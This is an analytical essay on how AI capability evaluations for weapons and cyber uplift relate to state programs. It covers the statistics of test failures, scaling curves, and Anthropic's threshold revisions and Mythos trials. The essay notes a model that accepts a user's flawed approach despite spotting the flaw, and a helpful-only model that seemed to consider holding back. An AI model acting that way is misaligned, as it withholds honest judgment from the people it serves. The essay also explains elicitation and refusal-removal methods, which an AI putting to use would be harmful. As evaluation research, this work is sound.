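Deterrence, treaties and intelligence services restrain states, but each has gaps, so evaluators still have reason to consider state programs. Deterrence does more to discourage a government from using a weapon than from building one. It also works poorly when the victim can't tell who attacked, so better concealment would weaken it further.

International inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after joining it. Chan and colleagues describe international efforts to prevent the misuse of biotechnology as underfunded and weakly enforced. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* reports that some think tanks expected the pandemic to increase governments' interest in biological weapons, though one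 also considered a future in which fear of another outbreak led to closer cooperation.

Intelligence has a better record in the nuclear field. Allison and Herzog count four secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. But intelligence services and diplomats also need to estimate how long a program would take, and a model that shortened the work could make those estimates too long. Testing can warn them of this. The objection is right that a developer cannot inspect or deter a foreign government, so much of a test's value depends on what governments do with the result.

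Another objection is that states will build their own models whatever evaluators find. This is plausible for a few states, but the cost of building a leading model still excludes most. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that only highly capable states would soon have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, though that forecast looked doubtful after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

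A developer's decision to release, restrict or better protect a model can change what states can do if they depend on models built by others. It has much less effect on states that build their own, though testing a comparable model could still give other governments some warning of what those states may soon be able to do.

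## What a bounded test can establish about a state

Anyone assessing what a state could do with a model has to reason from a much smaller test. A success in that test is much stronger evidence that a state could succeed than a failure is that a state would fail.

### Successes and failures

If a small team completes a task with a model's help, anyone with the same model and at least the team's resources and access should be able to complete it too. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound on what the model can do. If the team fails, the evaluator learns only that this team failed, with this much time, money, data and software.

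Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type in a test called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original test accurately measured one set-up but greatly understated what the model could do.

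A model may also fail a test for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system. AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower.

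Successful results also depend on test conditions, such as the disabled safeguards in AISI's Zero Energy test. Some tests tell the model whether its answer is right, which a real user may be unable to check. An evaluator who refines prompts on the same tasks used for scoring can overestimate a model's abilities, so AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends separate tasks for refinement and scoring. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

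### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that no attempt affects another. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At any higher rate, at least one success would have turned up more than 95 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, but the estimate is too high for very small tests. The exact limit after five failures is still 45 percent, and an evaluator whose experiments each take a month will seldom manage more than five before a release.

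Rare successes are easy to miss. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one if the true rate is 0.1 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If a model succeeds at a task about once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will miss this ability about nine times out of ten, while a state that makes 10,000 will almost certainly find it.

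Even if an evaluator made as many attempts as a state and failed every time, the state could still be likely to succeed. For example, 100 failures cannot rule out a success rate of 3 percent per attempt, and at that rate a state making 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 percent confidence that the state has no more than a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the evaluator would have to fail about 58 times, with no successes, for every attempt the state will make (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58).

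Thousands of repeated attempts are affordable for some computer tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular in early 2026, put the average cost of a long attempt at about $10, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $100,000. Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 100 attempts at $10 each all fail, they show only that a success probably costs more than $333, a third of what the evaluator spent. To show that a success would cost more than $10 million, the budget of RAND's fourth tier, an evaluator would have to spend $30 million without succeeding once.

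The same arithmetic gives a lower limit on the success rate when every run succeeds. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports success in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, which puts that limit at about 78 percent. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they cannot give a success rate for others.

A mixed result can leave a model's success rate very uncertain. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This shows that the model can complete the range, but its true success rate could be from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

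### Where counting attempts stops helping

These formulas treat the success rate as fixed, but it depends on the user's data, tools and staff as well as on the model. Suppose a test team succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, and a state with better tools would succeed 5 percent of the time. The state would have a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The evaluator could estimate the 0.1 percent rate accurately by making a million attempts with the original tools, but would learn nothing about the 5 percent rate. Similarly, more runs of CyberSecEval 2 would not have revealed what Naptime's software could do, and questions to a model without fine-tuning, however many, would not have shown what the phage researchers got from theirs after fine-tuning.

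In a real state program, engineers would also study each failure before trying again, so their tenth attempt should be better than their first.

Many short attempts cannot replace a long one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of a million tokens each would have used the same total, but presumably all would have failed.

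Counting can also exaggerate the danger. If a model fails because it lacks an essential fact, its success rate may be zero, in which case a state that repeated the same test 10,000 times would fail every time. The 3 percent limit after 100 failures is the highest success rate the evaluator cannot rule out, not an estimate of the state's chances.

### Four arguments for extending a result

An evaluator who cannot reproduce a state's conditions needs another reason to think that a failure in the test would also occur under those conditions. Each of the following arguments for that conclusion depends on an assumption that the test does not establish.

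| Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The model failed by a wide margin | The state's resources add less than the margin |
| Performance follows a known curve as effort grows | The curve continues, and the state mainly has more of the same kind of effort |
| Small tests can predict rare successes | The state's attempts resemble the test's, but are more numerous |
| Something essential is missing | No resource of the state can supply it or avoid the need for it |

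### Safety margins

If a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, an evaluator might conclude that even a well-resourced user could not make up the difference. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, the "safety buffer", from early Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies. The companies hoped that a model would show weaker warning signs before it became dangerous, leaving time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability might be smaller than expected, or that the two might appear together.

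The argument can be applied to states only with an estimate of how much their extra resources add to a model's performance. There is some evidence for computing. Evaluators often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at 80 percent reliability. The better software in Naptime raised the success rate about fourteenfold. A credible margin would have to exceed gains of this size and also allow for secret data and specialist staff, whose effects nobody has measured.

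The margin is also hard to measure when models complete nearly every task, because the test can't show how far they are from their limits. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100 percent on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber exercises, even with the small budget. The longest would take a person 12 hours.

A wide margin may be misleading even when an evaluator can measure it. A state's staff can do the easy parts of a project themselves, so a model that fails at those parts could still help with a harder one.

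### Performance against effort

An evaluator can learn more from plotting performance against effort than from a single score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and other researchers at the UK institute did this for the computing that a model uses while working on a task, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. They gave the models large token budgets, summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so their results show what any competent user could obtain.

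| Set of tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

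The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The gains in mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems.

For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, though the threshold was lenient: a model only had to gain one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Some gains were much larger. In the work with Irregular, AISI found that about 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

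On that evidence, success in cyber tasks grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, a billion tokens would bring the success rate to about 53 percent.

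The extra tokens would not be expensive for a state. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost about $12 to $850, depending on the model. An evaluator can afford that too, so there is little reason to extrapolate to a billion tokens instead of running the test.

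Extrapolation is more useful but less reliable when the state could spend far more than the evaluator. The trend line can't stay straight forever, because success rates can't exceed 100 percent, and it may flatten much sooner. AISI also cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

An average over 71 tasks can also rise smoothly because each increase in budget lets the model complete a few more, even though the model may fail any one task completely until the budget is large enough. A weapons program or an intelligence service usually cares about one particular project. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which are the most like a state's own work.

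The biggest limitation of these curves is that they measure only computing. Under Microsoft's policy, evaluators should extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to the attacker's, but nobody has published a comparable curve for secret data, years of laboratory work or access to a foreign network. The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues suggest what another resource, reliable feedback, might add. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Feedback made no statistically significant difference in mathematics. A state with a laboratory or an accurate copy of its target can supply feedback that an evaluator may lack, but the benefit will depend on the task.

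### Forecasting rare successes

Statistical methods can sometimes predict the results of far more attempts than anyone has made. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why predictions are often wrong when they come from the obvious method of plotting the share of problems solved against the number of attempts and extending the line.

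A model might have a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one set. In a second set, it might have a 20 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, it would solve an average of 10 percent of either set. With 100 attempts per problem, it would solve almost all of the first set but only half of the second. The long-run result depends mainly on the hardest problems, and a small test provides the least information about those.

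Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how difficulty varies across the problems, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and calculate the long-run result from that. They also make more attempts on problems the model has not yet solved. Their estimates were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tried, when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. However, they assume that the chance of solving a given problem stays the same across attempts, and they explicitly exclude methods in which the model learns from its failures, a restriction that a state would be unlikely to accept.

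In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked at many different questions instead of many attempts at one problem. They wanted to predict whether a model that had refused every harmful request in a small test would comply with at least one in a much larger set. For each request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which someone with full access to the model can often calculate without generating the answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values.

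Let p be the probability that the most dangerous of n requests gets a harmful answer. In this method, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The table shows a hypothetical example in which that factor is two-thirds. The evaluator measures the values in the top two rows and calculates the rest.

| Requests | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
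| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of tests, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low. That is impressive for events that did not occur in the small sample, but a factor of ten is a large error in a decision about weapons.

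The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. Both assumptions are more plausible for millions of ordinary customers than for a state. The experiments also mostly measure how often refusals fail. A state that holds the weights can train the refusals away, so a forecast that refusals will rarely fail offers little reassurance.

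### Bottlenecks

A test result can apply to a state when extra resources cannot remove the obstacle. If a country has no way of obtaining fissile material, it cannot build a nuclear weapon with a model's advice, however much staff or computing it has. Where it applies, this is the strongest of the four arguments because it does not depend on the size of the state's effort. But it follows from knowledge of the country and of physics, not from the test. It also applies least to established programs, which have already overcome most of the usual obstacles.

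Evaluators sometimes find that the model itself is the bottleneck. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps little where a model can't check its work, but that cannot be the full explanation, since scores barely rose with larger budgets even when the model saw its score after each answer. A flat curve over so wide a range of budgets is good evidence that more tokens alone would not help with these questions.

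A bounded test is weaker evidence about what a model could do with better tools or training. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may flatten because of how they ran the test, not because the model has reached its limit. Weaknesses also tend to shrink in newer models. For example, gpt-oss managed its time poorly, and newer models do this better.

### What evaluators have that attackers may lack

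Evaluators have resources too, including some that a state may lack. A developer can test a helpful-only version of its model, switch off the safeguards around it, read the probabilities behind its answers and fine-tune it. Its staff know the model better than anyone else and can test it before outsiders have access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

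In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart argued that such advantages could make evaluations informative about misuse. The evaluator only has to find what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything the model could do. If evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and still find none, the attackers will probably fail too.

Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but might not match states with large budgets and specialist expertise. They also thought evaluations at the time were extremely likely to miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability. The most thorough tests at the UK's AISI that year took several weeks, and the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

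The evaluators' advantages also depend on the weights staying secret. Barnett and Thiergart say that if attackers steal the weights, or the developer publishes them, the attackers will be on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. This is a problem for tests about states, which are the actors most likely to succeed at stealing weights. An evaluator who cites a special version of the model as a reason for confidence has to assume that the state could not obtain the weights and make such a version itself.

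Some developments since 2024 have strengthened the evaluators' position. Models now depend less on specially written software, as Barnett and Thiergart tentatively predicted, so a state's skill at building such software may give it less of an advantage. McFadyen and colleagues found large gains with simple methods, and the models that solved Zero Energy worked without human guidance. Evaluators also now use far larger budgets. In purely computational work, a leading developer may now be able to get as much out of its model as most states could.

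The publication of weights has made the advantages shorter-lived. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. That plan left at most 11 days in which outsiders could use the model but not retrain it. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. Anthropic had restricted the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. By the summer, a state could download a model that sometimes completed the same range, without stealing anything.

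Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore still holds for amateurs facing a well-protected closed model. For states, it now seems too pessimistic about computing and the skill needed to run a model. It still seems right about secret data, laboratories and access to real targets, which early access and helpful-only versions do not replace.

### Reporting a result

According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next threshold with existing methods "may soon be difficult or impossible." David Krueger told the Canadian parliament the same month that no amount of investment was likely to make tests able to prove safety in the foreseeable future. He is right about safety from every possible user, but an evaluator can still rule out a more limited claim, such as a success rate above 3 percent for a particular team and method, if the report states the conditions.

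Some reports already do this well. In April, AISI described Claude Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks after gaining access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Failures need equal care. The unsolved Elite challenges at Irregular do not show that such targets are beyond a state using GPT-6 Astra, particularly as the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

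For a test with no successes, a careful report would give the version of the model, the team, its data and tools, the budget and number of attempts, and the limit that follows from them. With invented details, it might read:

Two specialists made 100 independent attempts at the task, each with up to 50 million tokens, using a helpful-only version of the model, public data and standard software. None of the attempts succeeded, so the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate under these conditions is about 3 percent. The test does not provide an estimate for a state program with other data, tools or staff.

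## How developers have tested for well-resourced actors

Anthropic has published the fullest record of a developer trying to test for users with something like a state's resources. It has rewritten the relevant threshold at least twice since March 2025. It has judged one model after another to be below that threshold, though with less confidence as the models improved.

### Three wordings of one threshold

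Anthropic had trouble deciding how far its test results extended even before it wrote a threshold for states. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Its first policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between tests as models grew, but Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

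Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, added a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic said the update clarified which abilities would require stronger safeguards than the company then had. To test a model against this threshold directly, Anthropic would have needed a state program to take part, or at least reliable information about what one could already do.

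Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, said the danger came from moderately resourced actors, "including, for example, expert-backed teams", who might create new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic was still thinking mainly of weapons programs, and it cited a US State Department report as credible evidence that some operate in secret.

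Version 3.3 followed on 26 May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the test changed from whether a model could "significantly help" such actors to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic explains that a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The only reason in the log is a brief note that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

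| Version | What would cross the threshold | Easier to test than before | Harder to test than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state program | – | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant help to moderately resourced actors, such as expert-backed teams, with new chemical or biological weapons | Evaluators can recruit experts, and no longer have to cover nuclear weapons | Graders have no known weapon to compare a plan with |
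| 3.3 (May 2026) | Replacing a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team | Evaluators can compare generalists who use the model with real specialists, on harmless tasks | Very few such specialists exist |

Version 3.3 is the most practical of the three to test, because an evaluator no longer needs to know what a state could do without the model. It is also the narrowest, because it leaves out states that already employ the specialists and need no substitute, but might still finish their work years earlier with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

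### The rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, before version 3.0 took effect, so it first judged the model against the threshold for state programs. It assessed the model again later that month in its Risk Report. The table shows Anthropic's main numerical results.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on engineering harmless organisms | 0.603 | 0.14 for biologists with PhDs |
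| Difficult problems in analysing biological data | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
| Basic processing of genetic data (tested on Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 for experts |
| Six short tasks in computational biology | Passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper one on three | – |
| PhD-level experts planning how to reconstruct a difficult virus, with the model's help | 5.6 critical failures per plan | At least 1.8 needed for a rule-out |

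In the top three rows, the model outscored the people, so those tests could not help rule anything out. Anthropic also called the questions about harmless organisms a weak signal, with no clear link to the threshold. The judgment therefore depended on exercises with human experts. One was the virology trial in the last row. In another, experts used the model to write reports on new biological methods, and no report concerned every reviewer. In a third, specialists questioned the model for two days about designing weapons and found it useful for speed and breadth but not consistently original.

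The virology trial seems to have mattered most. In the model's system card, Anthropic concludes directly from the critical errors in that trial that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. One written exercise is limited evidence for that conclusion. A plan with five or six fatal mistakes is useless to someone who can only follow it as written, but a state program with a laboratory could find and correct them. The trial measured whether the plans would work and did not measure how many months they would save such a program.

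Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of automated biology tests but was slightly less helpful to the experts in the trial. Either higher scores do not reliably lead to better help, or the trial was too noisy to rank two similar models.

The plans had about three times as many critical failures as the trial required for a rule-out, which is a comfortable margin. Anthropic still described the rule-out as less clear than it would like. It said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how to connect a model's abilities to real risks, "partly because of information access restrictions". The margin is not very reassuring if Anthropic does not know how well the trial represents the danger.

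The Risk Report has the same problem. In it, Anthropic wrote that the threat was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations", and that it had not yet worked out which kinds of uplift would matter most. Anthropic rated the risk low, with substantial uncertainty. It had not extended its strongest biology filters to cover this threat and doubted that the benefit would justify hindering legitimate research.

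### The Mythos 5 trials

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026, Anthropic tested it in three exercises in which people used the model for a longer task. The biological and chemical trials used an earlier, helpful-only version, which occasionally seemed to consider refusing or holding back. Anthropic did not think this behavior had affected its conclusions.

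| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three | None reported | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| New chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model | Three chemists with only the internet | Moderate uplift, with plans that were plausible on paper |
| Defending a crop against a disease | Six teams of two, all with the model | Three teams had specialists and three had generalists | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

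Each team in the biological scenario had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. Such a team resembles an organisation more than a lone novice does, because its members can divide the work and question each other's ideas. The teams reported the least uplift in acquiring and producing the agent, two of the stages where historical programs had the most trouble. But the uplift figures are the teams' own estimates, and no teams worked on the same scenario unaided, so nobody can say how much worse the plans would have been without a model.

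The chemical trial did have a comparison group, and Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift over it. But with only ten chemists, seven with the model and three without, the difference would have to be very large to be convincing. If the outcome had been pass or fail, a standard exact test would have reached the usual 5 percent level only if at least six of the seven passed and all three of the others failed. Graders instead scored the plans on a scale, which can reveal smaller differences, but three people still give an unreliable estimate of what chemists can do alone.

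Separate chemistry experts tested the model and found that it helped more when users knew more science and put more effort into drawing out its abilities. If help grows with expertise, a test with moderately skilled users will understate what the model can do for a state program staffed by specialists, at least on tasks the specialists have not already mastered.

### Sixteen hours on a crop disease

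The crop exercise was harmless, but it produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be over the threshold. Participants had to protect rice from an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast fungus that resisted a type of RNA-based treatment. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models and had 16 hours. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on rice blast, and the other three were general microbiologists.

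Independent experts rated two of the three generalist teams above every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

Six teams are too few to be sure, because generalists would take both top places one time in five by chance even if the two kinds of team were equally good. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but the specialists could also have had a moderate advantage and been unlucky. All six teams used the model, so the exercise did not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The specialists also had only 16 hours, which may not have been enough time to use everything they knew.

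The graders also estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took the equivalent of two working days. If the average estimate is right, AI made them about 36 times as fast, but only at planning. If planning took one year of a ten-year weapons program, the same speedup would save nearly 12 months and leave nine years of other work.

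The six teams worked a total of 192 person-hours, slightly more than RAND's estimate for a single professional hacker on one operation. This is very little labour for a test about well-resourced actors, although the model may have done work that would otherwise have needed many more people.

### Why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below the threshold

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Its main reasons were two weaknesses that turned up in several exercises:

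- **Weak original thinking.** The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and its designs tended to be too complicated. When it did go beyond the literature, users needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.
- **Poor strategic judgment.** The model tended to accept the user's approach even when it had noticed a flaw. It was too optimistic about timelines and missed how small errors add up over a long project.

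These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a world-leading specialist, whose job is largely to have original ideas and recognise bad ones. They are less reassuring about a program that already has such a specialist, who could supply the ideas, reject the bad designs, and leave the literature, calculations and paperwork to the model.

Anthropic agrees that such a program could benefit from Mythos 5. It thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In the summary of the same document, it says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic can still conclude that Mythos 5 is below the threshold only because the threshold concerns replacing experts, not helping them. Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the older threshold,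 which was defined as significant help to moderately resourced actors.

Anthropic also urged caution about its results because AI models often do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and because ordinary users may lack the scientific and AI expertise to get the best out of them. A state can hire people with that expertise and give them months to practise. Anthropic expected that better prompting and supporting software could reduce some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and losing track of instructions in long sessions.

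The timing looks bad, because Anthropic raised the threshold only two weeks before it released a model that came close to it. Anthropic still took precautions with Mythos 5, even though it fell short of the threshold. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had new filters on advanced biology research, and only vetted users could apply for fuller access. In February Anthropic had doubted that such restrictions would be worthwhile. Mowshowitz expects companies in general to adjust a threshold when crossing it seems harmless and to take precautions when a model seems dangerous, regardless of the threshold's wording. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes the threshold much less useful as a promise to outsiders.

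### The August risk estimate

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. In it, according to Webull, the company again rated the risk from new biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and did not say that its models could replace scarce experts.

The August report also put numbers on the danger. Mowshowitz gives the estimates as follows:

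| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor tries to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | 1–10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5–20% |

The low figures multiply to 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and the high ones to 1 in 500. With ten such actors, these figures would give the overall range Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

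Mowshowitz thinks several of the numbers are too low, especially the chance of an accident. He also points out that Anthropic believes secret weapons programs already exist, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of 10 percent or less that a given actor will try. Anthropic could answer that most existing programs are not trying to make anything worse than COVID-19.

The bigger problem for an evaluator is that it is unclear how to use the trial results in this calculation. A model could change the chance that an attempt succeeds, but no trial measured that chance with or without a model. If Mythos 5 doubled it, the total risk would also double, and a finding of "moderate uplift" would not show whether this had happened.

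In the report, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI matters to them mainly for making new ones. Mowshowitz objects that making known weapons much easier to build would also be dangerous. He adds that a group may be missing only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply. This is most plausible for a mid-level program that lacks only one kind of specialist.

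The report also disclosed that Anthropic had mistakenly left its biology filters off for one group of contractors for almost a year. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. Webull reports that the company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. Still, a state that had placed someone among those contractors could have used the models without the filters, without stealing anything.

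### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. That month an outside group examined the public evidence for this decision in *Review of the CB risk determination*. The group agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold but thought the tests were too shallow for more powerful models.

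The reviewers were most concerned about how much depended on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main human evaluations, and only three commented on the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts. That would help, but the threshold limits how many Anthropic can find, because it refers to a small number of world-leading specialists. For many subjects there may not be ten in the world, and some of them may work for governments.

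The reviewers also thought the automated RNA design test, which Anthropic had used for Mythos 5 too, gave the model too few resources. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens. The tokens would cost $50 at the price of the public version. By the reviewers' figures, human experts in this field earn $150 to $250 an hour, so their time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The reviewers put the overall difference in resources at 2 to 10 times.

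This objection is strong because testing with a larger budget would be cheap. At the same price per token, an attempt with 50 million tokens would cost $2,500, a trivial sum for Anthropic and even more so for a state. Extra tokens do not help with every task, but only a test with a larger budget would show whether they help with this one. Mythos 5 had already matched some of the best of 57 human participants on the smaller budget.

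Finally, the reviewers found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had apparently not asked any third party to check its conclusion about biological and chemical weapons, although it had requested such a check for the risk that its models act against their developers' wishes. The consultancy Deloitte had run one of the expert panels for Mythos 5, but testing a model is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the company's decision. The reviewers suggest giving an independent assessor the unpublished data and the chance to ask questions, an arrangement they say SecureBio described in its report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report.

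Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 involved more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages and one about rare-earth elements. The larger groups partly address the complaint about too few participants, although the tests came too late for Mythos 5.1.

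Most participants (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that one set of submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The June estimate of 72.5 days was for a different task, so comparing it with the 15-day estimate does not show whether the newer model is more or less useful.

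No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A world-leading specialist should be able to produce a workable plan, so the low scores support Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. A team of bacteriophage experts got the highest overall score. Specialist knowledge still seemed to help in this exercise, unlike in the one on rice blast, which weakens the case that the models have generally made it unnecessary.

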